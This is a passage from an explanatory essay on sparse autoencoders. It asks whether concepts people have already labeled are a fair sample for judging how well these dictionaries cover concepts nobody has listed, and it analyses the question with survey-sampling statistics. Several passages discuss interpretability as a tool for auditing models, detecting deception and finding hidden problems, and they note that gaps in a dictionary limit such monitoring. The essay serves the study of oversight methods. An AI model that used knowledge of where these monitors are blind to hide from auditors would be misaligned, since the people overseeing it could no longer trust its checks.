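# Whether labeled concepts are a representative sample for judging how well sparse dictionaries cover unknown concepts

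## Sparse dictionaries, labeled concepts and what coverage means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. The result is a dictionary, a long list of directions that each ideally stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. Researchers often test a dictionary on labeled concepts, which are properties that people have already named and collected examples of, both with and without the property. They then use the scores to judge whether the dictionary would also pick up concepts that nobody thought to test. This treats the labeled concepts as a sample of all concepts, so the judgment is only as reliable as the sample is representative.

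### Activations and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, from several hundred dimensions in a small model to many thousands in a large one. Two hypotheses about these arrows motivate sparse dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) sets them out before applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents meaningful concepts as directions in the space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can use more such directions than the space has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to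 one another.

A feature is a direction or variable that the model itself uses. Features need not line up with neurons, the network's individual units. For example, one neuron in a well-studied vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Mixtures like this led researchers to look for something other than neurons to interpret. That reason is weaker now, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in multilayer perceptron layers are as sparse a basis as SAEs. A dictionary is therefore no longer the only plausible place to look for features.

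The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each entry of the dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. An entry, with its direction and its value on each input, is a latent, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

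$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with weight $\lambda$, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that sparsity is desirable because a whole body of text may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

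In a toy example with two dimensions and three latents, the direction $(1, 0)$ stands for "in New York state", $(0, 1)$ for "large city that is not a capital" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "New York City". (The concepts come from an example by Templeton and colleagues; the numbers are invented.) The activation $(3, 4)$ has overlaps of 3, 4 and 5 with these directions. A TopK encoder with $K = 1$ keeps the 5 and sets the others to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly, as $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. The other two latents could also have reconstructed it exactly, with values 3 and 4. But under the penalty version with $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for those two latents and 0.5 for the single latent, so training favors the single latent if the dictionary has room for it.

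If we delete the New York City entry and set $K = 1$, the encoder keeps the 4, the decoder returns $(0, 4)$, and the squared error is 9. With $K = 2$ the reconstruction is perfect again, but the code represents the city only as a combination of two more general latents. Whether such a dictionary "has" the concept of New York City depends on how we define "has", and much of the disagreement about coverage is about that definition.

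Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained, and the dictionaries lack any features in that remainder. The number of latents also overstates the largest dictionary's coverage, because about 65 percent of them never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

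This training uses no labels. Peng and colleagues contrast SAEs with concept bottleneck models, an older design in which people choose the concepts first and the network learns to detect them. An SAE learns its latents first, and they are named later, typically by a second language model that reads the texts on which a latent fires and proposes a description. Much of the literature, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Position*, calls the latents "features". The distinction between latents and features matters here because a model may use a feature for which the dictionary has no latent, and a dictionary may contain a latent that corresponds to nothing the model uses.

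### Linear and sparse probes

Researchers usually test a labeled concept with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internals whether the concept is present. A linear probe learns one weight for each dimension of the activation, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets for probing, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through the model, took the activation at the last token, after the model has processed the whole text, and fitted the probe to the labels.

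A sparse probe is trained on the same labels but uses only a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues computed each latent's average value on texts with the concept and on texts without it, then kept the $k$ latents with the largest gap between the two averages. They fitted the classifier on those $k$ latents alone, mostly with $k$ at 16 or 128. They scored both kinds of probe by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

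When a linear probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activation along a single direction. This doesn't show that the model treats that direction as a unit, because the probe can combine many features. If a sparse probe succeeds, a handful of latents contain the information. The most informative concepts are therefore those on which the linear probe does well and the sparse probe does badly. Most published comparisons have found this pattern, which counts against the dictionaries.

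### Three criteria for capturing a concept

Coverage is the share of a stated population of concepts that a dictionary captures by a stated criterion. The population is hard to specify because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a real language model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that it was unclear to them whether a set of "true concepts" exists. The criterion is easier to specify, but at least three are in use, and a dictionary can meet one and fail another on the same concept.

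The **dedicated latent** criterion requires the dictionary to contain an entry for the concept. To look for such entries, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase like "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model describe what each responds to. A human rater then judged whether the description singled out the concept. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just passed, but one for such physicists with Feynman only as an example did not. When experimenters have built the data and know the real features, they can also measure how closely a latent's direction lines up with a feature's.

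**Correct firing** requires the latent to fire when the concept is present, and only then. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the latent fires. Suppose 100 texts mention watermelons, and a latent fires on 50 texts, 45 of which mention watermelons. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.45. Someone who reads only the texts where it fires will see that most of them mention watermelons, but won't see the 55 watermelon texts it missed.

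Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They took texts that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated it. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 of the latents they examined scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain the misses, because human raters found 79 percent of the non-activating texts they checked indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 percent for real activating texts. But the researchers had already excluded roughly four in five of the 10,000 latents they drew, because those latents were rare or failed on shortened versions of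 their own examples.

A good match in direction does not guarantee that a latent fires for its feature either. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model with 32 known features and a bottleneck of 8 dimensions. A well-trained dictionary matched 22 of the features geometrically, but 2 of those never made their matched latent fire. One cause is pairs of features that point in exactly opposite directions. The standard score ignores sign, so one latent counts as a near-perfect match for both features, although its encoder responds to only one. The system is very small, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of large synthetic tests, scores the match in direction and the accuracy of firing separately.

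**Joint recovery.** The loosest criterion is that a few latents together reveal the concept, which is what a sparse probe tests. The New York dictionary with its third entry deleted meets this criterion but fails the stricter one of having a dedicated latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a case where even a faithful dictionary would fail the stricter criterion. A model might represent "is the letter L" as "is a capital L or a lowercase l", two features that a person groups under one name. A faithful dictionary would then have a latent for each feature and none for the letter itself. The weakness of joint recovery is that it depends on $k$, the number of latents the probe may use. If the probe may use thousands, it can recover almost anything that survives in the reconstruction, and passing no longer means that someone browsing the dictionary would notice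 the concept.

As a dictionary grows, its coverage can improve by one criterion and worsen by another. Templeton and colleagues found dedicated latents for more concepts in their larger dictionaries, while Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. The claim that larger dictionaries cover more concepts is therefore ambiguous without a stated criterion.

### Three senses of "unknown"

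The word "unknown" is equally ambiguous. Peng and colleagues, who argue that dictionaries are best suited to discovery, use it for a concept that the investigator could not have specified in advance as the answer to the question at hand. The concept may be an ordinary one, such as their example of "surprise". A researcher knows what surprise is, but did not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. A concept that is unforeseen in this sense could already have a labeled dataset that the investigator had no reason to use.

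Other concepts are easy to name once someone points them out, but nobody has collected examples of them. Peng and colleagues list descriptions of latents from several dictionaries, and many of them are of this kind, such as "something that ends in 'it'", people named Katie or Kathryn, speeches that criticize Congress for inaction, and the idea that everything is bigger in Texas. These concepts are missing from the tests because no one had a use for a dataset of them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), warns that a fixed set of concepts can miss the novel representations a model has learned.

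Some abstractions have no human word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe machine and human concepts as two overlapping sets and are most interested in the concepts that only machines have. Their example is move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled expert players, and any general pattern behind it is still not understood. Hewitt and colleagues also expect shared concepts to match less closely than they seem to. A unit that tracks something close to sentiment probably differs in systematic ways from what people mean by the word, which is easy to miss when the unit is labeled "sentiment".

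How well labeled concepts can stand in for unknown ones depends on whether "unknown" means unforeseen, unlabeled or unnamed. An unforeseen concept may still be on the lists that researchers test on. An unlabeled concept could have been on those lists, so its absence raises the question of how people chose what to label. A concept with no name could not have been on any list, and definitions that require a description in natural language, such as the one Peng and colleagues adopt, exclude it from the count.

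### The inference from labeled to unknown concepts

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The model represents the tested concepts, since linear probes can read them from its activations.
2. By some stated criterion, the dictionary fails to capture many of them.
3. As far as being captured by that criterion goes, the tested concepts resemble the unknown ones.
4. Therefore the dictionary probably misses a similar share of the unknown concepts.

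Experiments provide direct evidence about the first two premises. The third is an assumption about sampling that usually goes unstated. It is also needed to conclude that a dictionary that does well on the tested concepts will do well on the others. If labeled concepts are easier to capture than unknown ones, failure on them is an even worse sign for the rest, while success proves little. If they are harder to capture, success is more informative about the unknown concepts than failure is.

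Smith and colleagues partly followed this approach. They had no list of true features to check SAEs against. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something concrete, so they tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe detected it almost perfectly, and sparse probes did worse on unfamiliar data. They concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts this task needs, and counted that as evidence against SAEs.

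They also listed explanations that compete with a simple gap in the dictionary. A low probe score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though they have very different consequences for unknown concepts. Harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few of the model's own concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no short combination of latents for it, and we would learn nothing from the failure about features the model does use. Alternatively, the relevant directions might be missing from the dictionary or distorted in it, and that kind of fault could well extend to untested concepts.

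Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, argued that the experiment does not test completeness, because sparse probes might not generalize much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that the size of the gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept or because the SAEs are poor. That may be fair for the task itself, since a user who needs to detect harmful intent is badly served either way. But the argument does not carry over to unknown concepts, where the two possibilities support different conclusions. Nanda also treated that question separately, saying that finding "unknown unknowns" was still promising and that the team had not tested it.

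The practical importance of coverage is clearest when someone checks a model for problems that nobody foresaw. A linear probe needs labeled examples, which don't exist for an unforeseen problem. A dictionary can be used without them, which is much of its appeal for safety work, although people differ on how much of interpretability's value lies in finding such problems. Marks put only about 35 percent of the expected value there. A dictionary can help find a problem even if its coverage is incomplete. As Peng and colleagues point out, once a latent has suggested a concept, the investigator can label data for it directly and stop relying on the latent, so even a latent that fires on a third of the relevant cases may be enough to reveal the problem. Coverage matters more when an auditor wants to declare a model free of hidden problems, because finding nothing in the dictionary is informative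 only to the extent that the dictionary covers concepts the auditor cannot list.

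## Sampling assumptions that would let known concepts stand in for unknown ones

An auditor who uses test results for some concepts to estimate how well a dictionary covers all of them is like a pollster who uses some voters' answers to estimate the vote share among all voters. If one candidate's supporters are more willing to answer, the poll will be biased, and interviewing more people in the same way won't fix it. Survey statisticians have worked out how large this error is and what a pollster must assume to correct it, and their results apply to concepts almost unchanged.

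### The size of the selection error

Suppose a model represents $N$ concepts. For each one, let $C = 1$ if the dictionary captures it by the chosen criterion and $C = 0$ if not. Let $S = 1$ if people have labeled it and $S = 0$ if not. The average of $C$ over all $N$ concepts is the true coverage, and the average of $S$ is the labeled fraction, $f$. A test on labeled concepts gives the average of $C$ among the concepts with $S = 1$, which is the average of the product $SC$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true coverage leaves

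$$\bar{C}_{\text{labeled}} - \bar{C} = \frac{E[SC] - E[S]\,E[C]}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(C, S)}{f}$$

where $E$ is an average over all $N$ concepts. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The error is therefore

$$\bar{C}_{\text{labeled}} - \bar{C} = \rho_{C,S} \times \sigma_C \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived this identity for polls and other large datasets. It is algebraic, so it holds exactly for any sample, however collected, as long as the recorded values of $C$ are correct.

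Nobody knows how many concepts a large model represents, but suppose there are 10 million and people have labeled 1,000. Then $f$ is 0.0001 and the last factor is about 100. If the true coverage is 50 percent, $\sigma_C$ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.005 between capture and labeling then raises the measured coverage by $0.005 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.25$, to 75 percent.

Although small in absolute terms, a correlation of 0.005 is half the largest possible value here, about 0.01, which would require the dictionary to capture every labeled concept. The 5 million concepts that the dictionary captures include 750 labeled ones, and the 5 million that it misses include 250. People were therefore three times as likely to label a concept that the dictionary captures as one that it misses. This bias is substantial, but it is plausible if the properties that make a concept noticeable to people also make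 it easy for a dictionary to learn.

In general, if $r$ is the ratio of the two labeling rates, $p$ the true coverage and $q$ the coverage among labeled concepts, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This form does not contain $N$, which helps when $N$ is a guess. It also qualifies one of Meng's best-known conclusions, that for a fixed correlation, the error relative to the standard error of a random sample grows with the square root of the population. With a fixed number of labeled concepts, a larger $N$ also lowers the maximum possible correlation, and the error stays the same if the ratio $r$ does.

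Meng also converts the bias into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. In the example, the 1,000 labeled concepts are only as accurate as a random sample of four. Meng applied this method to a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A researcher who treats the 1,000 labeled concepts as random would report 75 percent, plus or minus about 3 points. Labeling more concepts in the same way would narrow that interval without removing the bias.

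Surveys of vaccination in India had errors of this kind. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to similar work on US surveys, objects that the framework leaves out every source of survey error except sampling. The objection applies to dictionaries too, because a test can record the wrong value of $C$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with randomly set and frozen components came close to trained ones when a probe used the single best latent. Some latents among tens of thousands will match a concept by chance, and even a random sample of concepts would not remove that error.

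We cannot calculate the correlation from the labeled concepts alone, since $S = 1$ for all of them. Meng could calculate it only because the true vote share was known after the election. No comparable figure is available for the concepts in a real language model, so any conclusion about the unlabeled ones depends on an assumption about how people chose the labeled ones.

### Labeling at random

The strongest assumption is that every concept had the same chance of being labeled. The expected correlation between being labeled and being captured by the dictionary is then zero, so even a modest sample would be enough. For example, the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled would be enough to estimate coverage to within about 9 percentage points. A somewhat weaker assumption, that people choose concepts for reasons unrelated to whether the dictionary captures them, has the same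 effect.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 7 percent chose their items purely by random sampling. Another 12 percent relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and 27 percent relied on it in part. Even a random sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame.

The ImageNet Challenge, an influential image recognition contest, sampled its classes with unusual care. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that the contest's organizers drew 1,000 classes at random from a database of more than 5,000, excluded some obscure ones, and later added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder. The original draw could support a claim about the database, but not about visual categories missing from the database, which takes its classes from an English dictionary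 of word meanings. The later changes also made the sample less representative of the database, and the dog breeds show that a test can be biased toward hard concepts as well as easy ones.

### Labeling at random within groups of similar concepts

Labeling could be far from random overall but close to random among similar concepts. Statisticians call data missing at random when the chance of recording a case depends only on observed variables. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that an analysis can then avoid selection bias by accounting for that chance. For concepts, this means sorting them into groups, called strata, and assuming that labeled and unlabeled concepts in the same stratum are equally easy to capture. Concepts could plausibly be sorted by how often they occur in text, how general they are, and whether the model represents each one along a single direction or needs several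 dimensions.

The case for including frequency is partly theoretical. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They prove that, under suitable conditions, dictionaries recover more of these features as they grow, starting with the most common. Whether real dictionaries behave this way has to be measured separately, but if they do even roughly, a list of mostly common concepts will overstate coverage.

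An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| Stratum | Coverage | Share of labeled concepts | Share of unknown concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Middling | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Rare | 5% | 10% | 70% |

Coverage among the labeled concepts is $0.7 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 5 = 77$ percent. Among the unknown ones it is $0.1 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 5 = 23$ percent. Both calculations use the same dictionary and the same coverage rate within each stratum, so the 54-point difference comes entirely from how the labeled and unknown concepts are distributed across strata.

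A researcher who knows both mixes can correct for this by counting each common labeled concept as one seventh of a concept and each rare one as seven, which lowers the estimate to 23 percent. But this correction requires some labeled concepts in every stratum. If nobody had labeled any rare concepts, the common and middling strata would contribute 19.5 percentage points and the rare stratum between 0 and 70, so coverage of the unknown concepts could be anywhere from 19.5 to 89.5 percent.

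Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 labeled concepts in these proportions, the ten rare ones carry 70 percent of the total weight, and the sample is only as precise as about 20 equally weighted concepts. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this usual calculation includes only the extra variance from unequal weights, not any selection bias that remains after weighting. If the strata were badly chosen and weighting left the correlation as strong as before, then by Meng's formula for weighted averages, these weights would make the error about 2.3 times larger.

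The hardest requirement is knowing the mix of unknown concepts. Researchers can count how often a nameable concept occurs in a body of text, but they have no list of the concepts nobody has thought of. They could sort the dictionary's own latents by how often they fire, but that would leave out the very concepts the dictionary missed. Labeled concepts may also be easier for a dictionary to learn than unlabeled ones of the same frequency, if people tend to name the concepts that stand out most sharply and sharp distinctions are easier to learn. Stratifying only by frequency would not reveal this difference.

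### Selection in a known direction

A weaker assumption is only about the sign of the correlation between whether a concept is labeled and how easily a dictionary captures it. If the correlation is positive, labeled concepts are easier to capture, so their coverage is an upper limit on overall coverage and only poor results can be extrapolated. If it is negative, their coverage is a lower limit, and only good results can be extrapolated.

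The table gives the range of true coverage under each assumption, treating the labeled concepts as a negligible fraction of all concepts and ignoring chance variation.

| Assumption | Test result of 20% | Test result of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled concepts are typical | 20% | 90% |
| Labeled concepts are easier, by any amount | 0–20% | 0–90% |
| Labeled concepts are easier, and people are at most 3 times as likely to label a captured concept | 8–20% | 75–90% |
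| Labeled concepts are harder, by any amount | 20–100% | 90–100% |

The third row follows from the ratio formula. Even when labeled concepts are easier, success on them can be considerable evidence that a dictionary covers unknown concepts, if the selection is mild. At a ratio of 10, though, the lower end for the 90 percent result drops to 47 percent. Someone who dismisses a good score because the test concepts were easy is therefore claiming both that the selection favored easy concepts and that it did so strongly.

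The choice of concepts can bias different tests in different directions, so pooling their results is risky. Smith and colleagues noted that the few successful applications with clear comparisons mostly involved simple concepts that are probably easy for SAEs, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used for searching text). Harmful intent, on which their own SAEs did badly, may be unusually hard, because the labels can depend on the values of whoever assigns them. Neither result would then extrapolate to other concepts, because we would expect both a good dictionary and a mediocre one to succeed on an easy concept and fail on a hard one.

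The sign can also depend on the criterion, since broad, familiar concepts may be harder than average by the dedicated-latent criterion but easier by joint recovery. Anyone who relies on the asymmetry therefore has to say which criterion it applies to.

### Worst-case bounds

It is also possible to assume nothing about how people chose the labeled concepts. The unlabeled concepts then count as all missed for the lower bound and all captured for the upper one:

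$$f\,\bar{C}_{\text{labeled}} \;\le\; \bar{C} \;\le\; f\,\bar{C}_{\text{labeled}} + (1 - f)$$

If the dictionary captures 750 of the 1,000 labeled concepts and there are 10 million concepts in all, its coverage is between 0.0075 and 99.9975 percent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this kind of analysis to Manski's work in 1989 and notes that the width of the range always equals the share of missing cases. Cochran tried similar bounds on surveys in 1953 but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up because they were often so wide.

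The bounds are useless as an estimate for an open-ended population of concepts, but they show how much of any narrower conclusion comes from the assumptions. They become useful when a population is small and people have labeled most of it. If a model represented exactly 50 US states and researchers had tested 45, the range would be only 10 percentage points wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) criticizes the habit of treating a quantity as either exactly learnable or not learnable at all. There are many intermediate cases, such as the third row of the table above, where a limit on the strength of selection narrows the range without fixing a number.

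### Arguments that need no representative sample

Some conclusions do not depend on how people chose the concepts. One exception disproves the claim that a dictionary captures everything a model represents, even if a critic went looking for the worst case. Smith and colleagues report a possible exception that does not depend on whether harmful intent is a single concept. Besides their sparse probes, they trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation. On unfamiliar data, these scored 0.048 lower in AUC than probes on the original activation, and 0.039 lower after the SAE had further training on chat data. On familiar test data, the difference was only about 0.002. So the reconstruction had lost information that helps to recognize harmful intent.

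Marks suggested that many researchers had hoped SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretation of a model. A single missed concept is a serious problem for that plan, but it is little evidence of what share of concepts a dictionary misses. Few people would claim that dictionaries miss nothing, since current ones fail to reconstruct much of the activation.

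One confirmed case is enough to show that a dictionary can reveal a concept nobody specified. But an auditor also needs to know how likely the dictionary is to reveal the particular concept behind a problem. A collection of successes is a poor sample for estimating that likelihood, because people are more likely to report searches that found something.

If researchers know why a dictionary misses a concept, they can predict that it will miss other concepts, labeled or not, to which the same cause applies. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were missing features specific to chat because the training data contained no conversations in which the model itself had written the replies. Further training on such conversations closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe. This is good evidence that the training data was part of the cause, and a reason to expect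 similar gaps for other concepts that arise mainly in chat, including ones nobody has listed.

The other half of the gap remained, and without a known cause we have no basis for extrapolating it to anything else. A causal argument also requires some knowledge of the unknown concepts. To predict that a dictionary will miss rare concepts, we don't need to identify them, but we do need to know that many of the concepts we care about are rare. A cause is more useful for extrapolation if it is specific. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues explain the poor results on labeled concepts partly by the fact that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This is true of every imperfect dictionary, but it doesn't show which concepts lose the most.

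### Estimating a level and ranking dictionaries

Researchers often want to know which of two dictionaries is better, without needing the coverage of either. This requires a weaker assumption. Let $D = C_A - C_B$ be the difference between dictionaries A and B on a given concept, which is 1 if only A captures it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. Meng's identity applies to $D$ as it does to $C$, so the measured difference is off by

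$$\rho_{D,S} \times \sigma_D \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Labeled concepts can be much easier to cover than the rest without distorting a comparison between two dictionaries, as long as they don't give one dictionary a particular advantage, because raising both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

ImageNet is the best-known case where this has worked. Researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, and the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' ranking stayed intact. In one comparison from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which used an easier version of the new test, each of the top 13 models moved by at most one place. Other image datasets have also shown large drops in accuracy but stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims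 about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how accurate a model will be elsewhere.

We can't safely assume the same for dictionaries. In the invented example, dictionary A captures 95, 50 and 5 percent of common, middling and rare concepts. Suppose dictionary B captures 80, 50 and 30 percent. A then captures more of the labeled mix (77 percent to B's 69), but B captures more of the unknown mix (39 percent to A's 23). The ranking can reverse like this whenever one design trades some performance on common concepts for better performance on rare ones. Tuning a dictionary on a list of common concepts will tend to make it more like A.

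Rankings of language models can also change from one set of test items to another. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared how models ranked on a benchmark's own items with how they ranked on other items retrieved for the same task. The agreement was often much lower than the small number of items could explain, and sometimes close to zero or negative. The suggested reason is that the two sets defined or scored the task differently.

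The evidence on SAEs gives little support for extrapolating close comparisons to unknown concepts. Chanin measured how well different quality scores agree in ranking the same SAEs. For SAEs of different designs, the average rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For four variants of one design it was 0.08, which is practically no agreement. Two versions of the same probing test, one using a single latent and the other ten, tended to rank those variants in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. Random differences between training runs explain part of this, since on several scores the top-ranked variant was different in each of three runs. If a ranking changes from one test on known concepts to another, we have little reason to trust it on unknown ones. Large differences between designs are a safer basis for extrapolation, although 0.44 is still far below what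 was found for the image datasets.

### Defining and weighting the population

All of this assumes that there is a population of $N$ concepts to sample from. The theory of atomic features gives conditions under which this holds. Peng and colleagues show that if a model's activations are exact sums of sparse features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the set of features is essentially unique. Any other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must have as many latents active on some inputs as this set does, and one with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many. $N$ would then be a fact about the model, even if nobody knows its value.

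The strict version of the theorem requires every combination of features up to the maximum number to occur, and real text will never contain most of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and that such a strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt the assumption behind it. They therefore tested its predictions on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had about 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different bodies of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. Critics of SAEs would have predicted less stability. Atomic features would lead training to keep finding the same directions, as it did here, but so could a quirk of the training method that recurs in every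 dictionary.

Even a unique list of features might not contain the labeled concepts. If the model splits "the letter L" into a capital and a lowercase feature, the concept is a combination of two members of the population and not a member itself. A researcher could count combinations as concepts, but 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the pairs. Researchers who adapt methods for counting unseen species to estimate how many features a dictionary has not yet found must also decide what counts as a feature.

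After defining the population, an auditor must still choose how much weight to give each concept. In the invented example, coverage of the unknown concepts was 23 percent when each had equal weight. Suppose a common concept occurs 100 times as often as a rare one, and a middling concept 10 times as often as a rare one. Weighting the same concepts by how often they occur raises coverage to 83 percent. If the auditor instead weights them by possible harm, and judges that 80 percent of it lies in the rare concepts and 20 percent in the middling ones, coverage is 14 percent.

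Smith and colleagues met the same problem when they scored how interpretable a dictionary's latents are. They imagined an SAE in which nearly every latent responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while a few unreadable latents account for most of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent if all latents counted equally, but poor if latents that fire often counted more. They recommend reporting both averages.

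The weights also determine whether a sample is representative. The labeled concepts in the example gave 77 percent, which is 54 points too high if each unknown concept counts once but only 6 points too low if each occurrence counts once. A test on common concepts may therefore be reasonable for estimating how much of an ordinary text a dictionary can account for, but very bad for estimating how much of a list of all concepts it contains. Weighting by importance is closest to what a safety auditor needs, but it is the hardest to do because nobody can judge a concept's importance without some idea of what the concept is.

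## Tests on labeled concepts and how their lists were chosen

For the best-known tests of sparse dictionaries, researchers took concepts from existing labeled datasets, descriptions of a dictionary's own latents, or a single problem that mattered for safety. None of these tests used a random sample of concepts. Each source biases the sample differently, and a list drawn from the latents' own descriptions cannot yield an estimate of coverage.

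### Datasets that already existed

Kantamneni and colleagues tested what a practitioner would gain from having a dictionary. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, and repeated the main tests on a similar model from Meta. For each of 113 datasets, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, including a linear probe. They kept the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added sparse probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. With plenty of balanced training data, a sparse probe was selected on 14 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. In a direct comparison, sparse probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of the datasets.

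The researchers also tested conditions in which they expected a dictionary to help: as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of positives and negatives, and up to half of the training labels flipped. Sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. When sparse probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, their win rate rose to 19.6 percent on a subset of 60 datasets. It dropped to 8.7 percent when the researchers let the ordinary probes combine information across tokens too.

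The 113 datasets cover a mix of concepts. By a count of the paper's list, 21 are labeled for whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure". Another 27 are labeled for a fact about a named person or place, such as an athlete's sport or the country a place is in, and 15 for a topic or category, including sections of a newspaper, types of cancer and kinds of IT support ticket. Concepts in the rest include sentiment, spam, hate speech, moral judgments, common-sense reasoning, grammar and logical entailment.

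Nearly half of the datasets (53) came from two earlier papers on what probes can find in language models. One of these papers, the source of all 21 phrases, used sparse probes to look for individual neurons that respond to particular concepts. Concepts suited to that search are probably easier than average for a dictionary that looks for single directions. But Kantamneni and colleagues also included datasets they expected to be hard for probes, such as the one about front-page headlines. It is therefore unclear whether the list as a whole leans toward easy or hard concepts.

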